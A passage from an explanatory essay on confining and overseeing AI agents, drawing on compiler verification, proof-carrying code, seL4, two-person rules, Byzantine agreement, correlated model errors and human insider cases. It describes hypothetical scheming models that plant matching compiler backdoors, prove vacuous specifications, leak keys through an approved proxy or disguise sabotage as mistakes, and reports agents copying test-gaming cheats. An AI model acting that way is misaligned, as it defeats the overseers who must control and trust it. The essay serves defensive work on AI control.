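Wheeler then tried the method on real compilers. The small C compiler tcc failed at first because of two non-malicious flaws: a known bug made it choose longer instructions than necessary, and it left two unused bytes in memory without a fixed value. After Wheeler worked around both, the results matched exactly. Given two Lisp compilers, one deliberately corrupted, the method identified the corrupted one, and the mismatched part pointed to a login program. The largest test used GCC, the standard compiler on Linux, with Intel's compiler as t. Wheeler could not use Fedora Linux's copy of GCC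 because Fedora had not kept enough information to rebuild it exactly, so he built a fresh copy, and the method worked.

This depends on t being free of hidden code that would affect both compilations in the same way. It may be slow, or even malicious in other respects. Wheeler thought Intel's compiler a plausible choice because a separate company made it and could not legally have copied much of GCC into it. John Knight and Nancy Leveson had shown in an experiment that independently written programs tend to fail on the same inputs. Wheeler argued that this did not undermine his method, because they had studied honest mistakes over a million inputs. Diverse double-compiling uses only the compiler's source code as input, and is meant to detect an elaborate, self-reproducing change that two teams would hardly make by accident.

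This reply is less convincing if one AI model works on both compilers. A scheming model could deliberately make matching changes to both, so their failures would be correlated even if the two companies had never dealt with each other. Wheeler's ways of making t more independent include differences in time, which now look especially useful. A compiler archived before AI models could program cannot contain anything a model inserted, as long as the archive is intact. The old compiler must also be able to compile the new source, which is not guaranteed. Intel's compiler could not easily handle several newer versions of GCC, and Fedora's own GCC could not compile one of its predecessors.

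Even a perfect match shows only that the executable does what the source describes, so malicious code in the source would pass. Public contests for deceptive programs have shown how innocent such code can look, so someone still has to read the source carefully.

### Proofs from a stranger

An untrusted author can take over part of that work. In *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (1996), Necula and Lee wanted an operating system to run a stranger's program at full speed inside its kernel. Necula's *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997) sets out the details. The host publishes a safety policy, and the stranger writes a program and attaches a formal proof that it obeys the policy. The host works out from the program itself which conditions would make it safe, and a small checker tests whether the proof establishes them. If it does, the program runs without further checks.

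The host does not need to know who wrote the program. If someone alters the code or the proof in transit, the proof will usually fail, and if it still passes, the altered program is safe too. A digital signature offers much less because it only identifies the author, and Necula points out that even trusted people make mistakes and sometimes act maliciously.

The method works because checking a proof is much easier than finding one. It takes a while to find two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051, but anyone can check in a few seconds that 83 × 97 is right, even if the answer came from an untrustworthy source.

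Necula's main example is a short function, hand-written in machine language, that adds the numbers in a list. Its proof guarantees that the function reads only memory it is allowed to read and that, if it finishes, it returns an integer. The policy does not require the integer to be the correct total. A version that always returned zero could pass, and so could one that took a few cents off every sum, like the payroll agent's dishonest overtime edit.

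The checker must be correct, so it should be small. In *A Trustworthy Proof Checker*, Appel, Michael and colleagues (2003) tried to build the smallest useful one for programs on Sparc processors. Its trusted computing base was less than 2,700 lines, compared with 50,000 to 200,000 for systems that run Java programs, which have a similar job. Early web browsers with Java had averaged one security bug per 3,000 lines. At that rate, the proof checker would have about one bug and the Java systems 17 to 67. Appel and colleagues also avoided software libraries and kept the checker short enough for people to examine in machine language, so they did not have to trust a compiler.

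Most of those lines, 1,865 in all, are the specification rather than the checker. They include 1,005 lines that describe what the Sparc's instructions do and 105 that define safety. An error in any of these definitions could change what the proof establishes. A bad axiom would be worse. Appel and colleagues show that adding one line that declares a symbol to be a proof of every statement would let an author prove a falsehood. The host therefore has to supply the axioms and the theorem, and accept only the proof from the untrusted author.

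### What 25 person-years of proof covers

Economy of mechanism matters even more for proving code correct than for reading it line by line. The best-known example is seL4, a microkernel, which is an operating system core that does as little as possible and leaves the rest to ordinary programs. According to Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind it, the original kernel had 8,700 lines of C and 600 of assembly code. The group verified 7,500 of the C lines. The proof is 200,000 lines long, and the whole project took about 25 person-years.

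The proof establishes that the kernel's C code behaves as its specification describes, whether the programs running on it are honest, faulty or malicious. This is about as much as anyone could ask of a guard against a capable AI model, because the guarantee does not depend on the defender being cleverer than the attacker. Testing gives no comparable assurance. Students and developers using the kernel had found 16 defects before the team verified its C code, and the verification found another 144. Many were simple typing errors, though some could have crashed the kernel or opened a security hole.

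The 2009 proof stopped at the C code and assumed a correct compiler, which left Thompson's attack open. The team has since closed this gap on some types of processor with an automatic tool that verifies the executable against the C code, as seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* explains. A dishonest compiler could therefore not add anything unnoticed. This is more direct than Wheeler's method because it does not need a second compiler.

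The team has also proved that the specification implies certain security properties, including confidentiality. The remaining assumptions are more awkward for a company that wants to confine an AI agent:

- About 340 lines of assembly in the ARM version and 1,200 lines of start-up code are outside the proof. People have reviewed them by hand.
- The hardware must work as the model of it predicts, and nobody may have tampered with it.
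- Some devices can write to memory directly, without going through the processor, and could overwrite the kernel. The software that drives such devices therefore needs verification too.
- The confidentiality proof covers storage channels inside the kernel but not timing channels. Lampson's trick of signalling through the speed of the machine is still possible unless the designers deal with it separately.

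Servers for AI models often fit these assumptions poorly. Their accelerators and network cards write to memory directly, and their processors have many cores. Trustworthy Systems' *The seL4 verification project* lists a multi-core version and protection against timing channels as work in progress.

A bigger kernel would also take far more work to verify. The seL4 team wrote about 27 lines of proof for every verified line of C. Some of this was groundwork that other projects could reuse, and the team estimated that a similar kernel would need only about six person-years of proof. Changes that affect many parts of the kernel at once take a lot of work to re-verify. A new system call that combined existing ones took a day to write and less than a week to re-verify. Re-verifying the kernel after adding interrupts, page tables and address spaces took 1.5 to 2 person-years, because every operation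 in the kernel had to preserve the properties that the new features needed.

Most systems have gone the other way. In 1973 the core of Multics occupied 628 kilobytes, which people considered very large. Karger and Schell compared it with SELinux, a security module that the US National Security Agency developed for Linux. The module and its example policy occupied 1,767 kilobytes, nearly three times as much, without counting Linux itself. They called complexity the biggest single enemy of security. A company that wanted a verified sandbox for its payroll agent would have to stop adding features, at least to the parts that enforce the policy.

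### When the model writes the guard

Karger and Schell had to break into a development machine to change Multics, but an AI model can change its developer's software as part of its job. Anthropic reported in a securities filing in October 2026 that its model Claude had written over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (LeMagIT, 2026), a French trade-press article, says in its headline that Claude now writes 90% of its own code. The two claims differ slightly, because the filing's figure covers one month of work on all sorts of software and excludes everything the company wrote before. The figure also doesn't show how much of the work concerned sandboxes, access controls or the servers that store the weights. But with a share that high, it would be surprising if Claude had written none of the code that confines it.

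The share is unlikely to shrink. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the filing as putting "closing the loop", or using AI to improve AI, at the core of the business plan. Anthropic could forbid models to touch the most sensitive parts, which may be practical for a small trusted base. But it would also need to know who or what wrote the third-party code in the compilers, libraries and operating systems underneath.

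Proof-carrying code suggests a different division of labour, in which the model may write the guard as long as it also proves that the guard meets a specification. The main obstacle used to be the human effort required. The seL4 proof took about 20 person-years, 11 of them specific to that kernel, while writing its top-level specification took about four months. A model that can write proofs would reduce the largest part of that effort without enlarging the trusted computing base, because a sound checker accepts only valid proofs, whoever wrote them.

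Mathematicians already use AI models in this way. In 2026 models proved several famous conjectures, and the proof checker Lean verified formal versions of the proofs. A reader can rely on such a result without trusting the model or knowing how it found the argument, provided that Lean is sound and the formal theorem matches the conjecture. The second condition is relatively easy to meet for a famous conjecture, because mathematicians have often spent decades stating and discussing it. A company's sandbox has no such agreed statement to prove, so someone has to write one.

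### Proving the wrong thing

Suppose the payroll company lets its agent rewrite the proxy that delivers software packages, and demands a proof with every change. The company wants the proxy to contact only approved package servers and to keep requests short. It writes a specification under which every request r that leaves the proxy must satisfy

destination(r) ∈ A and length(r) ≤ 200 bytes,

where A is the list of approved servers. If the agent delivers a new proxy with a valid proof, then no request will go to another address or exceed 200 bytes, even if the agent is hostile and far better at programming than anyone in the company. Nobody has to search the proxy's code for a hidden exception to either rule. The company still relies on the checker, the machine underneath and its own list of servers, but it no longer relies on the agent for these two properties.

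The agent should not write the specification as well. Appel and colleagues warn that an adversary who can choose the theorem may substitute one that is irrelevant or vacuous. For example, the agent might prove that the proxy blocks every forbidden request when strict mode is on, then deliver a proxy in which strict mode is always off. The proof would be valid, but it would not show that the delivered proxy blocks anything. A person therefore has to read the specification with the same suspicion they would apply to the code. Reading the specification is less work. For seL4, the top-level specification is about a third as long as the C code when both are in the same notation.

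Careful reading will not settle whether the specification requires the right things, and this gets harder when the policy starts out as a request in ordinary language. The seL4 team conceded that a cynic could say it had proved that the kernel has exactly the same bugs as the specification. The payroll company's specification has a serious bug. If the agent sends 500 requests a day at the full 200 bytes, it sends out 100,000 bytes, enough for 3,125 encryption keys of 256 bits each. The checker would accept the proxy, because every request would be short enough and go to an approved server.

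## Requiring two parties to agree, 1982 to now

A second reader of the proxy's specification might have noticed how much information 500 short requests a day can carry. Separation of privilege requires such a second review by making sensitive actions depend on the consent of two parties. Saltzer and Schroeder credited Roger Needham, a British computer scientist, with pointing out in 1973 that the idea applied to computers. Separation of privilege is the 1975 principle best suited to preventing harm done within granted authority, since a second party can refuse a dishonest change that the first was authorized to propose.

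### Who may hold the second key

The best-known two-party rule protects nuclear weapons. The US Air Force's *Nuclear Surety Tamper Control and Detection Programs* (2013) requires "no-lone zones", where at least two authorised people must be present during any task, so that nobody can tamper with a weapon alone. According to President and the Bomb's *Two-man rule*, the launch keys in missile silos are too far apart for one person to turn both in time.

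The Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon System Safety Program Manual* (2014) requires both members of a two-person team to be able to detect incorrect or unauthorised steps in the task, so a guard who does not understand the maintenance work cannot serve as the second person. The Air Force also restricts who may work together. Someone whose vetting is still provisional may team up with a fully certified colleague, but not with another provisionally vetted person. The person who controls entry to a zone may not form a team with the people inside it.

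Businesses use a similar rule against fraud. In 1987 David Clark, a computer scientist, and David Wilson, an accountant, argued that companies care more about keeping their records correct than keeping them secret, and that they prevent errors and fraud largely through separation of duty. Their most basic rule was that whoever writes or certifies a program for changing the records may not run it on the real ones. Clark and Wilson accepted that employees could defeat this by colluding. They suggested picking the people for each operation at random, so that two conspirators could not count on being picked together.

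Checking job titles is not enough either. A supervisor may fill in for a clerk and prepare a payment voucher, but must not then approve the same voucher. The computer therefore has to record who performed the earlier step. With AI agents, it would also have to identify which model did. If the payroll company gives separate accounts to the agent that writes code and the agent that reviews it, the code server will record two approvals even when both agents are copies of the same model.

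### Why one traitor takes four generals

*The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) shows exactly how many dishonest members a group can have and still reach agreement. It describes an army camped around a city, whose commander sends each lieutenant an order to attack or retreat. The lieutenants can send messages to one another. Any of the generals, including the commander, may be a traitor, and a traitor may tell different people different things. The loyal lieutenants must all follow the same order, and if the commander is loyal, they must follow the order the commander sent.

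With three generals and unsigned messages, one traitor can prevent the loyal generals from agreeing. Suppose the commander orders the first lieutenant to attack, but the second lieutenant reports an order to retreat. If the second lieutenant is lying, the first must obey the loyal commander and attack. But the commander may instead be the traitor and have given them different orders. The first lieutenant receives the same messages in both cases, so must attack in both. By the same reasoning, the second lieutenant must obey an order to retreat whatever the first reports. A treacherous commander can therefore make one loyal lieutenant attack and the other retreat.

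Adding a fourth general solves the problem. Each of the three lieutenants tells the other two what the commander ordered, then follows the majority of the three versions he has. If one lieutenant lies, each loyal lieutenant still has two true versions and one false one. If the commander lies, all the lieutenants are loyal and pass on what they heard, so they have the same three versions and make the same choice.

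In general, n parties can tolerate f liars only if

n ≥ 3f + 1.

Engineers had generally assumed that a system of three processors could tolerate a fault in one of them, until *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults* (Pease, Shostak and Lamport, 1980) showed that it could not. Digital signatures reduce the number of processors needed to tolerate f faulty ones to 2f + 1, because a faulty processor can no longer misreport what another one sent.

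Two people are enough to control a missile silo because they only have to prevent an unauthorized launch, and if they disagree, the missile isn't launched. The generals have a harder problem because they must act together. The payroll company can follow the silo's rule and hold back any change that either reviewer rejects. A dishonest reviewer can then block honest work, but a bad change still needs the other reviewer's approval.

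Agreement requires a limit on the number of faulty agents, which is a poor assumption for copies of an AI model. Tolerating f faulty agents takes at least 3f + 1 agents in total. Suppose a company runs ten copies each of three models, and one model is faulty. It then has ten faulty agents and needs 31 agents, but has only 30. Running more copies of the same three models would not fix this, while adding ten copies of a fourth, sound model would satisfy the formula. Lamport and colleagues prove the formula by having each of three generals simulate a third of a larger army, much as each model in effect controls a third of the company's agents. If all the agents run the same faulty model, they are all faulty, and no number of copies is enough.

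### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Two models from different companies might still fail on the same cases. Engineers encountered this problem in the 1980s with N-version programming, in which several teams separately write the same program and a vote among the results hides any one team's mistakes. The predicted gain in reliability depended on the assumption that the versions would fail independently, which Knight and Leveson tested in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

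Knight and Leveson had students at the University of Virginia and the University of California at Irvine write 27 versions of a program that uses radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. They told the students not to discuss the work, and each version had to pass 200 randomly generated tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 versions on one million more tests and compared the results with those of a well-tested reference program.

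Six versions never failed, and 23 succeeded on more than 99.9% of the tests. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 tests, when independent failures at the same rates would have produced about 126. Eight versions failed together on two tests. One version from Virginia failed 2,297 times and one from Irvine failed 936 times. They failed together on 325 tests, when independent failures would have overlapped on about two.

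Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in exact arithmetic but can fail when a computer rounds. More than one programmer, asked to check whether three points lie on a line, forgot that the angle at one of them can be 180 degrees as well as zero. Neither mistake came from the specification. Programmers who have never met make mistakes in the same places, probably because some parts of a problem are harder than others.

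Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles, a leading advocate of the technique, and several of his former students objected. They called the programming casual and the testing inadequate, and cited their own six-version study, in which only one pair among the 82 faults found before acceptance was identical. Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, nearly five years after first publishing the result. They answered that different faults can still make two programs fail on the same input, and that the critics had never tested for this. The critics' 64-page specification had prescribed the algorithms, so their versions had less room to differ.

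Knight and Leveson had the stronger case. They reported that a NASA-led study of 20 more versions from four universities had also rejected the assumption that versions fail independently. Knight and one of the critics, John Kelly, both co-wrote the paper on that study, *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* (Eckhardt, Caglayan and colleagues, 1991).

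Mark Joseph, another of the critics, raised an objection that is more reasonable in a security setting. He wanted to count a vote as failed only if a majority gave similar wrong answers, so a disagreement would not count as a failure. Knight and Leveson replied that, by this definition, a program that always stopped would be perfectly reliable. Stopping is a serious problem in an aircraft, which needs an answer, but a payroll change can wait until somebody has looked into the disagreement.

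Extra versions still reduced failures in the experiment. An average version failed about 7 times in 10,000, while an average voting group of three failed about 4 times in 100,000, roughly 17 times less often. If the versions had failed independently, the groups would have failed only about once in a million.

### What a shared cause does to the odds

Two reviewers who each miss 10% of the payroll agent's bad changes let 1% past if their mistakes are independent, and up to 10% if their mistakes coincide. Most pairs probably fall in between. Suppose that 30% of each one's misses have a cause that affects both, such as a misunderstanding of overtime law. Three bad changes in every hundred then fool both reviewers for that reason. Each reviewer misses another seven independently, so the share that gets past both is about

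0.03 + 0.07² = 0.0349,

or 3.5%. The next table extends the calculation to more reviewers. The last column is for copies of one model with exactly the same blind spots.

| Reviewers | Independent misses | 30% of misses shared | All misses shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 3.5% | 10% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 3.03% | 10% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 3.0002% | 10% |

In the third column, the second reviewer provides nearly all the benefit. Adding more reviewers of the same kind cannot bring the figure below 3%, and a company that assumed the reviewers were independent would think five of them 3,000 times safer than they are.

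### Do language models make the same mistakes?

Language models make the same mistakes much more often than chance would predict. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, against 33% expected by chance. On a leaderboard with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed somewhat more, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. When one model marked another's answers, it accepted wrong answers that it would have given itself, which inflated the scores of weaker models.

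Wrong answer keys could explain part of this, because two models that both give the right answer would seem to share an error. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) checked for this in a test of rough numerical estimates. About 5.5% of the answers in the key looked doubtful, but removing them changed the average error by only about 5%. The errors of different models had a correlation of about 0.65, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means perfectly matched. Repeated answers from a single model varied independently around that model's own average, so asking it 30 times cancelled the random variation but not the model's bias.

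Newer and stronger models have the same problem. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) tested 15 frontier models on 480 questions and reported that all 15 were wrong on 3.3% of them. A standard calculation from the average correlation between pairs of models predicted 0.11%. Using only one model from each company did not eliminate the difference. The average correlation between pairs can therefore look tolerable even when a few errors would get past every reviewer.

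How a company combines the verdicts also matters. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%. If any reviewer could block a change, one correct reviewer would be enough to stop a bad change, but there would also be many false alarms. If 15 reviewers each wrongly rejected 5% of good changes, independently, they would block 54% of good changes.

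People seem to differ from one another more than models do. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, and cites earlier research in which the correlation for human forecasters was typically 0.1 to 0.3. The figures come from different sets of questions, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

Exams and forecasts are only a rough guide to code review. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) offers a closer comparison. Two reviews by the same model had 52.2% of their findings in common, so even a second copy finds some things that the first missed. This makes the 10% in the table's last column a worst case for honest mistakes. It would not be reassuring if the model were scheming, because both copies might then approve the same bad change without having to conspire.

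### Cheating that spreads

Independent parties can lose their independence once they see each other's work. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent got a programming problem in which one test expected a wrong answer, so correct code would always fail it. The instructions forbade tailoring the code to the tests, and an honest agent could submit code that failed or report the problem. Some agents cheated by writing code that produced the expected wrong answer.

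Of the agents that worked alone, 7% cheated. Agents in teams could read a record of their teammates' code, with code that had passed the tests marked as accepted. Of those that saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, all copies of one OpenAI model, and planted one cheater in each. Each agent could see six neighbours' latest code, this time without any mark of acceptance. On the first problem, the share of cheats rose from 11% to 30% over the next three rounds. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

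Comparing neighbours could overstate how much cheating spreads, because some problems may tempt all the agents to cheat. Vaid's experiments that changed only the record provide better evidence. Adding a single accepted cheat to the record raised cheating from 9% to 86% in GPT-4.1, an older model. But Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases, and none of the 3,055 agents cheated when the networks moved on to a second problem.

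Vaid had an AI reviewer check the submissions, and it rejected 171 of 172 cheats. But the rejected code stayed in the record, and 59 of the 172 agents who then read it cheated. The cheat bypassed the reviewer through the shared record, so the principle of least common mechanism supports separation of privilege here. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* also describes bad behaviour spreading between agents in a real incident.

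Vaid recommends accepting work only after it passes hidden tests, and suggests studying whether removing rejected cheats from the record would stop cheating from spreading. Cutting off all contact between agents would also keep them from reading each other's warnings. In the networks where honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, cheating was at 12% after three rounds instead of 30%. The payroll company might keep its reviewers apart until each has given a verdict and let them talk afterwards.

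### The price of independence

Using a reviewer model from another company probably gives only partial independence. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on using AI models to build, defend and test software, reports that mixing models reduces shared failures, but by less than half as much as it would if the models failed independently. Companies train on much of the same public text, so a different company name is weak evidence that a reviewer will fail differently. Vaid's results also suggest that a model's company is a poor guide to its behavior. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied a cheat, but Vaid cites Hu and colleagues (2026), who found that the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

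The payroll company would have to measure the overlap itself, and repeat this whenever a supplier updated a model. It could plant known bad changes and count how many get past both reviewers. With 100 planted changes, it should expect one joint miss if the reviewers are independent and three or four if they share 30% of their misses, too small a difference to tell the two cases apart reliably. With 1,000, it should expect 10 or 35. The test becomes impractical where failures must be extremely rare. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, concluded that no experiment could justify assuming independence at the reliability such systems need. Planted mistakes are also a poor test of a scheming reviewer, which might catch all of them and let through a change it cared about.

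A weaker second reviewer can be the better choice. If the first reviewer misses 10% of bad changes and the second independently misses 20%, then 0.1 × 0.2 = 2% get past both, compared with 3.5% for the stronger pair that shares 30% of its misses. A company may face this choice in practice, since accurate models tend to make similar mistakes. Choosing the weaker, independent reviewer would probably mean more false alarms.

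Giving the second reviewer a different method may help more than giving it a different model. Knight and Leveson noted that hardware designers create diversity deliberately, by looking for ways parts could fail together and changing the design accordingly. At the payroll company, one reviewer could read the proposed code while an ordinary program calculates last month's wages with the old and new versions and lists every employee whose pay differs. An edit that diverts a few cents from each payment might look innocent in the code but would show up in the list. The comparison would miss an edit that takes effect only next year, but the reviewer reading the code might catch it.

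Both checks still depend on someone knowing the correct wages. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* points out that a group of models, however large, judges software against a specification it did not write. If the specification misstates the overtime rules, every reviewer who relies on it will approve the same mistake. To avoid this, someone could write the second check directly from the employment contracts, without looking at the specification.

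Such duplication used to be expensive. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that N versions of a program cost about N times as much as one, and that language models have revived interest in the technique by making programs cheap to write. But the cheapest way to get five versions is to ask one model five times, and those versions are also the most likely to repeat the same mistakes.

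A human reviewer is probably more independent of the agent than another model, if the person reaches a verdict before reading the AI reviewer's. But human review takes time. If the agent proposes 300 changes in a night and each takes five minutes to check, the company's reviewers must spend 25 hours checking them before the next night's batch arrives.

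## From human insiders to AI models, 1987–2026

The people who review the payroll agent's changes could misuse their position too. Security specialists call anyone with legitimate access an insider, and have long known that permissions alone cannot stop a dishonest one. So organisations also try to choose insiders carefully, watch how they use their access and remove those who abuse it.

The *Common Sense Guide to Managing Insider Risk* (Gardner, Horneman and colleagues, 2021), from Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, is based on more than 3,000 cases, including theft, fraud, sabotage and espionage. Its definition of an insider threat also covers people who do damage by accident. Every case ended in a conviction or a finding of liability, so the collection excludes insiders who were never caught or held liable.

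The guide recommends 22 practices. It says employers should work out which assets matter most, check people when hiring them and give them only the access their jobs require. For secret information this is the "need to know" rule, a form of least privilege. Employers should also log what people do, establish what behaviour is normal so that they can spot anything unusual, and have a procedure for ending employees' access when they leave. Gardner and colleagues also recommend positive incentives, and report that employees who feel supported by their organisation misbehave less.

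US federal standards require much of this. FedRAMP, the programme that approves cloud services for government use, reproduces NIST's current rules in *Personnel Security (PS)*. Organisations must screen people before giving them access, rescreen them later, disable their access within a set time when they leave, and have a formal process for punishing those who break the rules. FedRAMP's *Program Management (PM)* adds an insider threat programme with an incident team from several disciplines. An older edition of the NIST guidance, reproduced on the site STIG Viewer, also calls for monitoring individual employees on classified government computers and for sharing information between personnel, legal and security offices.

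### A spy with ordinary access

Robert Hanssen joined the FBI in 1976, began spying for the Soviet Union in 1979 and continued, with long breaks, until his arrest in 2001. At least three of the people he betrayed were executed. The main public account is the US Justice Department's *A Review of the FBI's Performance* (DOJ Office of the Inspector General, 2003).

In 1987 Hanssen became a supervisor in the FBI's Soviet Analytical Unit, a job he found "overwhelmingly attractive" because it gave him broad access to secrets. An FBI task force was then trying to find out how the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, had discovered the FBI's two most important sources inside the KGB. Hanssen had named both to the KGB, but that September the task force reported that there was no evidence of a Soviet spy in the bureau. The FBI controlled its documents so poorly that the task force could not determine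 which employees had known about the two men.

Later Hanssen relied heavily on the FBI's computerised case files. Route Fifty's *Info security a low priority for FBI, report finds* (2002) describes a 2002 review of FBI security, which concluded that he had used only his ordinary access rights on that system. Its access restrictions seemed to work when people applied them properly. But the system was so hard to use that staff routinely copied restricted information into unrestricted files, the kind of failure that the principle of psychological acceptability warns about. Hanssen also searched for his own name and address to see whether anyone was investigating him. The system could record such searches, but the FBI checked the records only after an allegation of wrongdoing.

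Hanssen sometimes exceeded his access rights. In the early 1990s he broke into his colleagues' hard drives, grew nervous and reported the break-in as a security flaw he had discovered. Nobody questioned his account. When technicians later found that he had tried to install password-breaking software, they referred the matter to the FBI's security programs manager. Hanssen told the manager he had needed it to connect a colour printer, and suffered no consequences.

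The FBI's vetting was little better. It reinvestigated Hanssen once in 25 years, without interviewing him, and mostly consulted the kind of references an employee chooses. It never gave him a lie detector test. His colleagues saw a devout Catholic with six children and strong anti-Communist views. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General concluded that the FBI had simply trusted its employees to stay loyal.

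Hanssen told investigators that he "would never have done it" if he had thought the risk of detection was very great. A convicted spy's account of his own motives is weak evidence, but his behaviour partly supports it. He stopped spying in 1991, when the Soviet Union was collapsing and he knew that a new search for spies had begun. But two years later he approached a Russian intelligence officer in a garage and identified himself as an FBI agent, which suggests that he was not weighing the risks carefully.

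After pursuing an innocent CIA officer for years, the FBI found Hanssen because it received information that identified him. Fixing the underlying problems took much longer. In 2007, the inspector general credited the FBI with creating a unit to detect spies but found that it had still not fully adopted measures to track suspicious behaviour by its staff, according to Fox News' *FBI still vulnerable to moles 6 years after Robert Hanssen arrest*.

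### Warnings and false alarms

Other organisations have failed to stop insiders, as the FBI did. *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (Bunn and Sagan, 2014) collects failures from many of them as lessons for the managers of nuclear sites. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who spied for Moscow, passed lie detector tests. Leonid Smirnov had worked at a Russian nuclear plant for many years before he stole 1.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium in 1992. Vetting at hiring does little to stop someone who becomes a thief later. Extra guards may not help either, since in one database guards committed 41% of the insider thefts at guarded non-nuclear sites.

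Behavioural monitoring might catch many saboteurs, but it could also flag many harmless employees. Bunn and Sagan cite a study of computer sabotage in which 97% of the saboteurs had already worried a supervisor or colleague, and 92% of the cases followed a dismissal, dispute, demotion or similar event. Many harmless employees also worry their colleagues or fail to get along with their managers. The study covered only saboteurs, so its figures do not show how many of these employees a monitor would flag.

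Too many false alarms can make a monitor useless. At Y-12, a US site that stores weapons-grade uranium, a new detection system produced ten times as many false alarms as the old one. In 2012 an 82-year-old nun and two other protesters got through four fences and set off several detectors. Nobody checked until the protesters had been hammering for some time on the wall of the building that held the uranium.

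The reason is partly arithmetic. Suppose that 0.1% of an organisation's 100,000 employees are hostile, and that its monitor flags 99% of hostile employees and 1% of the others. It then flags 99 of the 100 hostile employees and 999 of the 99,900 others, so the chance that a flagged employee is hostile is only

99 / (99 + 999) ≈ 9%.

Expecting an answer near 99% ignores how rare hostile employees are, a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, argued that the false-alarm rate therefore limits intrusion detection systems. In the example, catching all 100 hostile employees instead of 99 barely changes the chance that an alarm is right, but cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% raises that chance to about 50%. The table shows this chance for a monitor that catches 99% of hostile employees.

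| Hostile share of staff | 1% false positives | 0.1% false positives | 0.01% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1% | 9% | 50% |
| 0.1% | 9% | 50% | 91% |
| 1% | 50% | 91% | 99% |

*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes the resulting dilemma: acting on every alarm is expensive, but ignoring alarms makes the monitor pointless. The FBI's leaders faced a similar dilemma after Ames's arrest in 1994, when managers asked for random lie detector tests. The leaders refused, largely because they feared false positives, a reasonable worry that nevertheless left them with no test at all.

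Investigators who suspect a human insider can often wait and gather more evidence. Once the FBI suspected Hanssen, it gave him a job at headquarters where it could watch him, and arrested him after a three-month investigation. An organisation that suspects an AI agent may not have that long to investigate.

### From the sealed box to the office

AI researchers at first hoped that if they kept a model away from anything it could harm, they would not have to judge its conduct. In the 2010s they called this boxing. *The AGI Containment Problem* (2016) dealt with how to stop an AI with general abilities like a person's from tampering with its surroundings or distorting what researchers observed during tests. *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (2017) used "boxing", "containment" and "confinement", Lampson's term from 1973, as synonyms.

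Boxing had the same weakness as Lampson's total isolation. A model that can send nothing out cannot deliver any work. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) cites the philosopher David Chalmers's view that a truly leakproof system is "impossible, or at least pointless". *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016) makes the computability argument that Alfonseca and colleagues later published, and also warns that any communication with a boxed superintelligence could be risky.

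*The AGI Containment Problem* was more practical. It said the measures proposed so far seemed too burdensome for competitive projects, and examined whether lighter ones could still reduce the risk. It recommended developing them early, although it said that an AI smart enough to cause concern could be many decades away. Ten years later, companies were giving agents access to their own code and networks because that was where the agents were useful.

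In 2023 researchers at Redwood Research, a nonprofit, started AI control, a research programme on keeping AI systems safe even if the model is trying to cause harm.

Google DeepMind adopted this aim for its own agents in June 2026. Shah and Flynn (2026) wrote in *Securing the future of AI agents* that the company would treat untrusted agents as potential "insider threats", like a rogue employee with access to the office. Training models to be safe remains its main defence, and the new plan is meant to limit the damage if that training has failed. Kahn (2026), in *Google DeepMind unveils plan to protect itself from its own rogue AI*, lists three kinds of harm that concern the company: losing control of a model, sabotage of the work it was given, and direct harm such as the theft of model weights.

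According to Axios' *Google DeepMind prepares for rogue AI agents*, the company thinks truly dangerous autonomous agents do not exist yet. It has examined about one million coding tasks with a prototype monitor that sends suspicious events to people for review. Shah and Flynn report that most flagged events did not come from hostile intent. Often the agent had misinterpreted its instructions or been too eager to achieve the user's goal.

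This resembles the experience with people. Bunn and Sagan quote a security expert who thinks careless employees are a greater threat than malicious ones. Permissions and monitoring can also prevent some accidents, so they are useful even if no agent is hostile. But the finding is only limited evidence that the agents have no hidden aims. Shah and Flynn's announcement gives no figures for the remaining events, and a monitor can only count what it flags. A hostile agent would also have good reason to disguise its actions as honest mistakes.

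### Testing the comparison

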